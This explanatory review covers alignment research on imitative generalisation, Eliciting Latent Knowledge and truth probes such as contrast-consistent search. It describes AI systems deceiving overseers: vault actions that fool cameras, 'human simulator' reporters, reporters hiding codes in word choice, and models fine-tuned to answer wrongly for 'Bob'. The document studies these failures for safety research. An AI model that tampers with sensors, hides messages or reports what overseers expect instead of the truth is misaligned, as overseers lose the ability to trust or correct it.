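A small example shows why the sign of the divergence matters. Suppose two hypotheses are equally plausible beforehand, and the data have a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Bayes' rule then gives the first hypothesis a probability of 80%. If the divergence is subtracted, this 80/20 split scores −0.69 and complete certainty in the first hypothesis scores −0.92. If it is added, the split scores −0.31 and certainty scores 0.47, so the search would select a text that is far too confident.

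With the sign corrected, Barnes's claim that the scheme matches a Bayesian update on all of D holds in principle if the likelihood term averages the log probabilities over the hypotheses in *z* and the search can find the best text. Barnes told Filan that *z* should be a whole distribution rather than a single best guess, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that every concrete description of the method so far amounts to searching for a single best guess.

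### Objections and replies

Much of the early discussion took place in the comments under Barnes's post, and her replies often rely on two other proposals for supervising AI. In *amplification*, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to models that imitate people, and combines the answers. Another model then learns to imitate the whole process. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides which one won.

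Richard Ngo doubted that people can supply a useful prior. He argued that they are bad at judging the probability of even simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science. Barnes replied that science mostly improves the likelihood by collecting more data. Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, so scientists still need a prior to choose among them, and they prefer simple and elegant theories. She also argued that the best available prior is that of a person with good assistance. If such a person thought a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it.

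Ngo's other worry about the prior was that *z* will contain a great many claims, and he didn't know how anyone could judge the probability that they are all true. Barnes suggested asking people only whether a particular change makes the text more or less plausible, but she wasn't sure how serious the problem would be in practice.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* shows why this problem could be serious. If a text makes 1,000 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 0.00004. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 99%. The natural logarithms of these two probabilities differ by about 10, which could easily decide which text is chosen, and a person who reads one claim at a time cannot see this difference.

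Checking claims in small groups doesn't fully solve this. *Notes on Learning the Prior* illustrates why with a four-sided die. In one version of the example, claim A is true if the die shows 1 or 2, and claim B is true if it shows 1 or 3. If claim C is true on 1 or 4, all three claims are true together a quarter of the time. If C is true on 2 or 3, they are never all true. In both cases, each claim has a probability of one half and each pair has a probability of one quarter, so someone who checked every pair would notice no difference.

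Developers also cannot count on sorting the claims into separate groups. *Notes on Learning the Prior* examines an argument by Geoffrey Irving, who imagined a text model that moves in small steps from a sentence about huskies to one about ripe tomatoes. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, so there is no natural place to divide them.

Ngo also asked why the scheme needs separate networks, when developers could train one model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, then penalise explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing would force the explanations to match the model's actual reasoning, so they might not reveal how it will behave on new questions. Imitative generalisation instead tests a text by having people use it to make predictions.

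Sanghyeon Seo, another commenter, illustrated the difference with battles. In the past, 50 soldiers beat 5 and 150 beat 15, and the next battle will be 50 against 10. "The larger army wins", "an even number beats an odd number" and "an army exactly ten times as large wins" all fit both results. People would find only the first plausible, so the search would select it. The final network would then predict that the 50 will win, because a person using this rule would predict that.

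The winning *z* represents what a person would conclude from D, so David Krueger suggested asking people for that conclusion directly. Barnes answered that D is too large for anyone to study. A person can judge how plausible a text is and what it implies about one example, and the computer then adds up these judgements over the whole of D.

Lukas Finnveden asked whether the scheme makes AI safer, or only more capable, if developers already have amplification or debate. Barnes thought safety and capability were hard to separate. Some answers depend on patterns across a huge data set. Without *z*, developers could search the data again for every such question, which would be extremely slow, or refuse to trust the answers, which would make the system less useful. They could also trust the answers without checking them, which would be unsafe. A good *z* would summarise the patterns once, in a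 form that people and debating models could cite, so developers could check answers that they now have to take on trust. The answer to Finnveden's question therefore depends largely on whether anyone can produce such a *z*.

### Trials with rules in plain language

Barnes told Filan in an April 2021 interview that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work". Researchers have nonetheless built several systems that search for predictive rules written in ordinary language, and each includes some parts of imitative generalisation.

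*Learning with Latent Language* (2017) came before Christiano's proposal. Its system first learns from tasks that people have described in words. For a new task, it generates candidate descriptions and keeps the one that lets a neural network make the fewest errors on the training examples. Like Christiano's proposal, it searches for a text *z* that helps with prediction. People's descriptions influence which candidates it generates, but nobody judges how plausible a candidate is, and a network, rather than a person, uses the description to make predictions.

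Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, added a prior fitted to human judgements. His first test used the number game, in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that follow a hidden rule and rate how likely other numbers are to follow it. Given the same examples, a language model proposes up to 100 rules in English and translates each into code that lists the numbers that fit it. The system then weights each rule by its prior and likelihood and combines the rules' predictions.

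Ellis computes the likelihood by treating each example as a random draw from the numbers that fit the rule, apart from a small chance of error. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Seven numbers up to 100 are powers of two, so under that rule the examples have a probability of (1/7)⁴, or about 1 in 2,400. Under "even numbers" the probability is (1/50)⁴, or about 1 in 6 million. But under the rule "2, 8, 16 or 64", which fits only those four numbers, it is 1 in 256. People would reject that rule as contrived, so the prior has to outweigh its ninefold advantage over "powers of two".

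Ellis adjusted the prior until the system's predictions matched the average ratings of eight participants, rather than asking people how plausible the rules were. He then tested it on ratings he had held back. The fit was very close with 50 to 100 proposed rules, closer than with a language model's own prior and much closer than when the system wrote its rules as Python code. Ellis reports that the fitted prior also improved average accuracy on concept-learning tasks.

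This experiment covers the text, the search and a human prior, but computer code applies the rules, so it does not test whether people could predict with them. It also has no separate set D′ on which people label a sample for a network to imitate. The number game has only 100 possible answers, and its rules are only a few words long, so developers can learn little from it about texts with thousands of interacting claims.

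*Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) replaces a network's weights with text. A language model follows the text to make predictions, and training rewrites the text to improve them. The finished text usually describes the pattern the system found in the data. Developers can write what they know about a problem into the text, which gives human beliefs some influence, but the method does not train a model of how plausible people find each candidate text. As in the 2017 system, no person has to make predictions with the result.

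Language models have thus made the search over texts easier. Christiano and Barnes both expected this search to be very difficult, and both suggested training a model to imitate how people think up hypotheses. Ellis's language model does something similar without special training, at least for short rules. But all three systems leave out the human predictions that Barnes relied on to show that a text is useful to people. A language model might follow a text that people would find useless, or interpret a phrase in a way that no person would.

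### Text or an annotated network

Some knowledge may be impossible to put into a text of any practical length. Barnes notes that even dog breeds are easier to teach with pictures than with words. If a blind worker had only a text to help her label photographs, it would have to contain instructions for calculating edges and shapes from individual pixels. Protein folding may be even harder to explain, because nobody has an intuitive grasp of it that the instructions could draw on.

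Christiano at first hoped to manage very long texts without writing them out in full. Another model would produce whichever passage a person needed, and amplification or debate would help her use it. The models assisting her would also be networks, so developers would have to train them on questions from D′ as well as D. Otherwise the scheme would again rely on how a network behaves on unfamiliar questions.

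Barnes proposes instead that *z* be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. One note might be that a certain unit detects dogs' ears, and another that the final unit detects huskies. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together, and people judge how plausible the combination is and use it to predict. The blind worker could then read off that the units for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat are active. Developers could make the search easier by starting from a network they have already trained on D.

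The drawback is that faithfulness becomes a problem again, because a note can be wrong about the unit it describes. If the search labelled a snow detector "husky detector", workers would predict just as well on D, where all the huskies are on snow. Barnes hopes the prior would catch this, since a person could see that the supposed husky detector responds to snow and ignores ears, tail and coat. But the person could see this only if the notes on the units that detect those features were correct.

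Barnes told Filan that predictions would expose some false notes. If a unit that detects boats were labelled "pointed ears", workers who relied on that note would mislabel dogs. This works only for notes that people use, because a worker who just copies the network's final answer will predict equally well whether or not the other notes are true.

Barnes raised the extreme case in which *z* contains a large network and the single instruction to copy its output. This *z* would fit D extremely well, but people would be trusting an opaque network on D′, as they were before. The human prior has to count against it, and the husky numbers show how weak that protection is on a large data set. If the opaque network predicts even slightly better per example than anything people can understand, enough data will outweigh the prior. The scheme can therefore succeed on large data sets only if some understandable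 *z* predicts about as well as the network.

The same condition applies to *Microscope AI*, an idea from Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the internals of neural networks. Developers would train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves instead of deploying the network, which might act on goals of its own. They could also inspect each piece of knowledge before relying on it. Barnes sees the two ideas as converging, since Microscope AI extracts an understandable description from a finished network, while imitative generalisation searches for such a description directly and uses people's predictions to test it. She mentions an early example, OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the units in several vision networks respond to. Its builders learned a lot about dog breeds from it, though it is unclear whether people could use everything those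 networks have learned.

About a year after his original post, Christiano wrote that *z* would probably have to resemble the opaque network's weights to predict as well as the network does. He added that this seemed very hard and might only restate the original problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalisation could then become a version of Microscope AI. The 2021 and 2022 proposals to train a reporter also start from the opaque network, and are meant to get answers from it without first making all of its knowledge readable.

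## Eliciting latent knowledge: training a reporter on a predictor's internals (2021 to 2022)

Imitative generalisation looks for something that people can read and that predicts as well as an opaque network. If no such thing exists, developers could keep the opaque network and train a second model to answer questions about what the network represents. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety. They call the opaque network the *predictor* and the second model the *reporter*. People would not need to understand how the predictor works, as long as the reporter's answers matched what the predictor represents as true.

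### The vault and the two reporters

Their example is an imaginary vault that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but the vault's many devices interact in ways too complicated for her to control, so a computer chooses the actions. The predictor receives recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these forecasts, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a program searches for the actions with the highest predicted rating.

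The search will accept any actions that lead to a good-looking video, and these may include replacing the diamond with a fake or interfering with the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them, and she would have to keep improving them to stay ahead of her own security system. Christiano and his colleagues look inside the predictor for the information the cameras miss. If the predictor correctly forecasts that a diamond will appear on screen after a thief has taken the real one, its computation must somehow take account of the trick that puts the picture there.

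In their simplest design, the predictor first infers what is happening and then turns the result into a video. The reporter is a second output branch that reads the activations from the first stage and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on situations that people fully understand. For instance, they might let a weak AI run the vault so that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly when a stronger AI does something nobody can follow.

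To see why this might fail, Christiano, Cotra and Xu suppose that both the predictor and the people reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A direct translator would find the diamond among the predictor's variables and convert its position into the person's terms. A human simulator would use only the actions and the forecast video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and give that as its answer.

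The two reporters would answer the question about the pedestal as follows:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Label from people | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen that visibly rips | A diamond on a torn screen | No | No | No |
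| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | A diamond | None they can rely on | No | Yes |

Both reporters score perfectly on the first three rows, and more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them. Mistakes in the labels would give the human simulator a higher score, because it reproduces them. Christiano and his colleagues set the problem of mistaken labels aside because developers can reduce it in several ways. Developers could penalise only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative, use an AI critic to point out doubtful labels, and recheck the few labels that influence the reporter most.

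### Testing ideas against the worst case

Christiano, Cotra and Xu tested possible solutions on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a predictor that might exist and a bad reporter that the method could produce from it. The builder may argue that this scenario is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If that fails, the builder has to propose another method.

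A single plausible failure, however unlikely, is enough to defeat a method. The breaker may therefore assume the predictor uses a Bayes net, although real networks are much messier. Christiano and his colleagues see no reason why a good method should fail in this simple case, and doubt a messier predictor would make the problem easier.

The rules also restrict the breaker, who must show that the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question and that the predictor has the information to answer it correctly. Suppose a predictor represents the world as constantly changing fields. If someone has replaced a chair with an identical one, the reporter is clearly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even though philosophers could argue about whether any chair in such a world is ever "the same chair" from one minute to the next. Christiano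 and his colleagues demand correct answers only in clear cases like this one. They think this may be enough for safety, because people who can tell whether they are safe can leave harder questions until they know more.

The builder's solution may also use only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, because developers would be tempted to skip a method that needed much more. Several of the counterexamples depend on this limit.

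Christiano and his colleagues chose this strict standard because a method that works for AI systems of human ability might fail soon after systems pass that level, and experiments on weaker systems might not reveal the problem in advance. The standard also let them work quickly, because they could reject many methods on paper in the time one experiment would take.

### Giving the labellers more information

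The two reporters give different answers only when people are fooled, so the builder can try to get correct labels for some of those cases. A trusted person could operate the vault and try to deceive others who are watching. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong.

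The breaker answers with a better human simulator that checks for all hundred flaws. Because it uses everything that people understand, the operator can make it fail only with tricks that the predictor has also missed, which would make the direct translator fail too. But an AI might tamper by exploiting an effect in transistors that no person knows about. If the predictor represented this effect, the direct translator would report the tampering, but the improved human simulator would not.

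The builder could next use AI assistants to teach people more science. Christiano and his colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and competent, although nobody knows how to guarantee this. The breaker objects that adjusting a network's weights may produce knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. With the resources available to the builder, people would then learn only part of what the predictor has learned. A human simulator with that part of the knowledge would match all their labels and still miss tampering that depends on the rest.

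Imitative generalisation might close this gap by searching directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would help them predict best. But the best picture may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people who adopted it could forecast the video accurately and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call this an *ontology mismatch*, meaning that the predictor and the person divide the world into different kinds of things. They worry most about untidy mismatches, in which the predictor's variables are neither larger nor smaller versions of human concepts. In that case, someone still has to find the right translation, which is the problem the builder started with.

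### Penalising the way a reporter computes

If labels cannot separate the reporters, the builder can look at how they compute their answers. Training would then minimise

*error on the labelled questions + λ × penalty*

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters have zero error, so the one with the smaller penalty wins.

A penalty on complexity may select the direct translator for a small predictor but the human simulator for a larger one. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. The human model has a fixed size, but the translation may keep growing as the predictor gets larger and less like a person. Suppose the human model takes a million weights to describe. If the translation takes 100,000, the penalty selects the direct translator. If a later predictor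 needs a translation of ten million weights, the penalty selects the human simulator.

Christiano and his colleagues give a precise example in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The predictor simulates every cell. The people in the example see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of moving objects. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its size grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator has to store the rules by which people expect the objects to behave, and the size of those rules grows more slowly. The human simulator is therefore simpler if the objects are large enough.

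The builder could instead penalise computation time. A human simulator must work through much of the human model to answer even one question, while a direct translator can look the answer up in the predictor. But this may also be slow if the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on many of them. The direct translator still has one advantage, because it can use difficult reasoning that the predictor has already done and a human simulator would need to repeat. This would matter if the training questions were hard enough, but the breaker can suppose that they are not. A question that requires breaking a code is hard, for example, but both reporters might fail to answer it. Christiano and his colleagues found this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones and left open whether a clever set of questions could overcome it.

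Another penalty relies on the predictor computing the video last. A direct translator can stop reading once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but a human simulator needs the later prediction of what the camera will show. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation that leads to the activations it reads.

The breaker imagines a thief who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the theft is still uncertain, but people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can reduce its penalty by answering "yes" as soon as it is clear either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This shortcut gives correct answers whenever people are right, so training could select it, and the reporter would then give the wrong answer about this thief.

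Other checks compare answers across many situations. Suppose a harmless-looking action helps to corrupt the camera. When the vault takes this action, the predictor gives tampering a 49% probability and successful protection of the diamond 1%, and treats the two as independent. The camera therefore shows a diamond about half the time. People don't know what the action does and think tampering is as unlikely as successful protection. When the video shows a diamond, the human simulator therefore explains it by one of the two, but rarely both. Averaged over all cases, it gives each a probability of about 25%, and the combination well under 1%. If the two were independent, they should occur together in about 6% of cases. People could notice that they occur together too rarely, even if they could not tell which individual answers were wrong.

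The breaker's reporter would have to adjust its answers until such patterns disappeared. It might do this without repeating the predictor's full computation, by using a model only slightly better than people's own to find where they are mistaken. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suspect that a reporter could always cheat in some way like this, but they call this argument "very far from watertight".

Christiano and his colleagues were most interested in an approach that would examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room now to still be there a minute later. A direct translator's answers might meet this expectation because the predictor's activations for these two facts are strongly linked. A human simulator's would meet it because the simulator gives answers that people would find consistent. Christiano and his colleagues could not define such a "reason"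 precisely enough to use it in training, but the approach would reward faithfulness more directly than a penalty on size or speed.

### What the prize competition drew in

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited others to play the builder and offered up to $50,000 for a proposal. *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") reports that the Center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal won a prize if it overcame all the counterexamples the organisers had listed so far. The organisers had new counterexamples for the families of winning proposals, so a prize did not indicate that a method would work in the worst case.

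Some entrants reasoned that a human simulator must contain a model of people. They proposed training a second network to predict human beliefs from the reporter's activations, and penalising the reporter whenever this network succeeded. The organisers objected that training could produce a scrambled human simulator, which would give the same answers but store its model of people in a form the second network could not use. If simulating people is much simpler than translating the predictor, even a scrambled simulator may be simpler than a translator. Proposals of this kind received honourable mentions.

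Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, because a direct translator can distinguish two situations that produce identical videos, while a human simulator gives the same answer in both. But a reporter could also get this reward by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to choose among explanations that people would accept.

Many prize-winning proposals tried to reward useful information rather than variety alone. In the most common version, a second AI tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter scores well if the guess is close. The natural language autoencoders of 2026 also train on reconstruction from text. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Entrants therefore limited each answer to a few options and required the answers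 to be consistent with one another. Even then, the reporter might put its code into facts that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could leave out such irrelevant questions, but when people suspect tampering, they cannot check many of the relevant facts either.

Rewarding the reporter for answers that let people predict the rest of the video would not help. The human simulator uses the whole forecast to choose its answers, and it describes a world that works as people expect. Someone who reasons from that description may predict the video better than someone given a true account of a mechanism she doesn't understand. In that case, the reward would favor the human simulator over a faithful reporter.

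Two other prize-winning ideas relied on gradual change. In one, a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Once the thief is fast enough to do this between two frames, a human simulator's answer suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the events have hardly changed. Developers could penalise such jumps between situations where the predictor's activations are similar. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then reverse a sentence's meaning while changing very few activations, so the direct translator's answer would have to jump as well.

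The second idea was to start with a predictor simple enough that direct translation would be easiest, and then improve the predictor and reporter together in small steps. The Alignment Research Center replied that the predictor may later add a completely new way of predicting. Even if the predictor relies on the new method only slightly at first, the direct translator needs a new set of rules to read it. A human simulator might be simpler for that part, so the finished reporter could be part direct translator and part human simulator.

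### Practising on an imitated human

All these methods train the reporter separately from the predictor's main task. Another proposal would make translation useful for prediction itself, by having the predictor do some of its reasoning in a network that imitates a person. The imitation stays fixed while the other parts learn. The process has four steps:

1. The predictor works on a forecast for part of its allotted time.
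2. An encoder converts its internal state into a state of the imitated human's network, which continues the reasoning for a while.
3. A decoder carries the results back, and the predictor finishes the forecast.
4. The encoder converts the predictor's final state into the human network once more, and the reporter reads its answers from there.

Training would adjust the encoder to improve both the forecasts and the answers to labelled questions. If the encoder gave the imitated human a false account of the vault, the reasoning in step 2 would probably be wasted and the forecast would be worse. Developers would also randomize the timing of the handover, so that the encoder could not easily use one description for reasoning and another for reporting.

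The weakness is that a description can help someone reason without being true. The encoder might show the imitated human what several imaginary extra cameras would record. This would help in most situations, including all those in the training questions. But if a thief could have fooled the extra cameras too, the imitated human would believe that the diamond was safe, and the reporter would give that answer.

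The Alignment Research Center gave a more extreme counterexample to proposals of this type. The encoder could describe an imaginary computer in the corner of the room whose output determines what happens next. The imitated human would then spend its time working out what that computer does, which the predictor could use to do an unrelated calculation. The forecast would improve, but the description would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

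### Cheap interpretations

A direct translator works like a dictionary that connects human words with parts of the predictor. Training looks for a dictionary that makes the labelled answers true, but one objection from logic is that a great many dictionaries may do so. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation, so sentences are easy to make true if their symbols can stand for anything. A dictionary might match every label while using "diamond" for something unrelated to diamonds.

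For example, suppose that a predictor has a million activations, each switching on or off like an independent coin toss, and that people have labelled 30 situations. The chance that a particular activation matches all 30 labels by luck is about one in a billion, so probably none of them does. But a dictionary could also define "the diamond is present" as two particular activations being equal. There are about 500 billion pairs of activations, and about 470 of them would match every label by luck.

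Accidental matches like these would fail on about half of any new labelled cases, so developers could easily expose them with more data. A penalty on complexity would also help by limiting the number of possible dictionaries. Neither remedy works against a dictionary that points to the predictor's model of what people believe. Such a dictionary is a form of human simulator, and it would still match the labels wherever people are right. The objection therefore adds little to the problem of labels, but it shows that training a model to "translate" the predictor does not ensure a correct translation.

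One response is to make the reporter use the predictor's structure. Researchers could interpret small parts of the network, train the reporter to reproduce their explanations, and follow each representation from when it first appears in training. The reporter would then learn from people who had studied the predictor, instead of people who had only watched the video. But it would also learn any systematic mistakes in their explanations, and it would have to apply their methods to parts they could not explain. Christiano, Cotra and Xu add that researchers would still have to choose between interpretations. If a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the activations, researchers may also see structure in the network only because they expected to find it. They would need a rule for telling a real match from an invented one, and such a rule could be used to train a reporter.

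### Whether the problem needs a complete solution

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some uses of a predictor may not require its latent knowledge. The vault's owner wants the diamond, and the video is only evidence about it. But someone who wants a mathematical proof could ask a predictor what a skilled mathematician would write, then check the proof line by line. The predicted text is what she wants, so a reporter has no hidden fact to reveal.

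This works best when people can check the result. If they can't, they have to trust the author the predictor imitates, and they may not know who that is. A predictor that forecasts a research paper from ten years ahead might represent the paper's author as an AI system with aims of its own, and the text might not reveal this. To find out, developers would again need information that only the predictor represents. Under this argument, developers need a reporter in fewer cases, but they still need one for plans whose physical consequences people cannot follow.

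The worst-case standard may also be stricter than practice requires. A counterexample shows that a method could fail for some possible predictor, but not that training would produce that predictor. Christiano, Cotra and Xu thought it plausible that a reporter trained only on easy questions would answer hard ones correctly, because reading off what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer. They wanted a method that did not depend on this. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Formal work in 2026 examined what feedback alone can guarantee.

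If a powerful system had to be protected without further research, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes training many reporters with different labels and penalties, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. It argues that this might well work for an ontology mismatch, but would probably fail for large predictors that contain their own learning or planning processes, because each process could hold knowledge that needs a reporter.

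Researchers cannot tell from counterexamples worked out on paper how often real networks produce human simulators. They can measure this using questions whose answers they know but withhold from training, and they began to do so in experiments with probes in 2022.

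## Probes for truth and how far they generalise (from 2022)

A probe for truth is a weighted sum of the numbers in one activation, which makes it about the simplest reporter anyone could train. Researchers can train thousands of probes with little compute and test them even on models that have learned to give wrong answers.

### Contrast-consistent search

Most probes learn from labels, so they may pick up what people believe instead of what the target model represents as true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels. They relied on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. They expected few features inside a language model other than truth to obey this rule, so searching for one that does might find truth.

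Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts by answering each question both ways. For "Are cats mammals?", one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and the researcher copies the model's activation for each. A probe could separate these two groups just by detecting the last word. To prevent this, she subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and does the same for "No". The probe then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise, on average over all questions,

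*loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²*

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when the probe assigns a probability of zero to at least one of the answers.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
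| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle rows show why CCS needs both terms. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy the first term, and one that always output 0 would satisfy the second, but neither would distinguish true statements from false ones.

To answer a question, the researcher averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). In the top row this gives 0.85, so the answer is "yes". However, a probe that gave 0 to every true text and 1 to every false one would also have zero loss, so the researcher can't tell from the loss which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the more accurate one.

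"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of CCS, a probe trained without labels, on six models, including T5 and GPT-J. The ten data sets covered film reviews, news topics, story endings and common sense. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often. These averages leave out T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten data sets. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the information in the activations.

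Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before each new one. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence, from a single model, that a probe can stay accurate when the model's outputs become less accurate.

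### Why the loss cannot identify truth

A zero loss is very little evidence of what a probe has found. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that CCS can reach zero loss with any division of the questions into two groups, even one that has nothing to do with the right answers. Both terms of the loss are zero if the probe gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for every question in one group, and the reverse for every question in the other. The probe can do this using any feature that flips between the two texts of a pair. Statisticians call this an *identifiability* problem, because the training objective does not determine which of many features the probe will find.

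The proof shows that such probes exist, but a weighted sum may not be able to express them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They added a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to each of a set of film reviews. On the original reviews, CCS probes usually separated positive reviews from negative ones. With the added words, their accuracy fell to 50%, or chance, and many of them instead perfectly separated the reviews containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed".

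Both texts in a pair contain the same extra word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them equal scores and have a high loss. The successful probes must have used a combination found in only one text of each pair, such as "Banana" with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative". Chinchilla's activations evidently represented this useless combination more prominently than the sentiment of the review.

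A person's opinion had the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues introduced a character called Alice, described her as an expert whom everyone copies, and added a randomly chosen verdict from her to each review. The probes then predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. In a subtler test, the prompt never gave Alice's answer to the current question. It showed earlier examples in which she classified texts correctly unless they were about companies, where she always gave a wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

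A belief that someone else holds obeys the same rule of logic as the truth, so CCS can find the probe equivalent of a human simulator. Burns had suggested in 2022 that a model would contain only a few such features, which researchers could list and choose from. Farquhar and colleagues argued instead that the list could be very long, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

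*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, the final word, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. It proposes a further normalisation for such cases. This could remove distractions like "Banana", but it would not show which of the remaining features represents the model's own view and which represents Alice's.

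The logical rule may not have contributed much to the early results. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most and has no term for consistency. The two methods gave much the same answers.

### Models trained to err for Bob

Labelled probes avoid some of these problems, but they have to work where labels are missing. Researchers can test this by building models that give wrong answers to questions with known answers. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023, revised 2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 data sets. The resulting 96 models answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when "Bob" does. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model should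 tell Bob that 41 + 22 = 73 is true.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's questions only. There, "what is true" and "what the model will output" are the same, so a probe could learn either. On Bob's questions the two differ, which shows which one the probe has learned. They scored each probe by

*share of gap recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

AUC is again the chance that the probe ranks a random true case above a random false one. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

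The best method, a labelled probe that reads both texts of a contrast pair, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, or 75% of the gap when calculated from unrounded scores. At least in these models, a simple probe usually gave the true answer. This is direct evidence against the worst case theorists had feared, in which a reporter trained on easy questions merely repeats what its trainers would believe.

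Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, but some on later layers followed Bob's answers. Both kinds could do well on Alice's questions, so a developer can't tell them apart by their accuracy there. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe performs close to its best on the training task.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test. It needs no labels, so it could also train on Bob's questions and the hard ones, which was the original reason for using it. When Mallen and colleagues added these questions to the training data, the share of the gap it recovered dropped to 15%.

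There are several reasons to think that knowledge planted in this way is easier to find than knowledge a model hides unprompted:

- The fine-tuning that taught Bob's errors also rewarded correct answers to the same kind of question for Alice, so the model had been trained directly to compute them.
- The name "Bob" marks every case in which the answer should be wrong. The model can work out the truth as usual and switch answers near the end, which would fit the difference between middle and later layers.
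- Most of the models received only a light form of fine-tuning, called LoRA, that makes a small adjustment to the original weights. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the best probe's share in the harder test fell from 76% to 69% (without the largest model).

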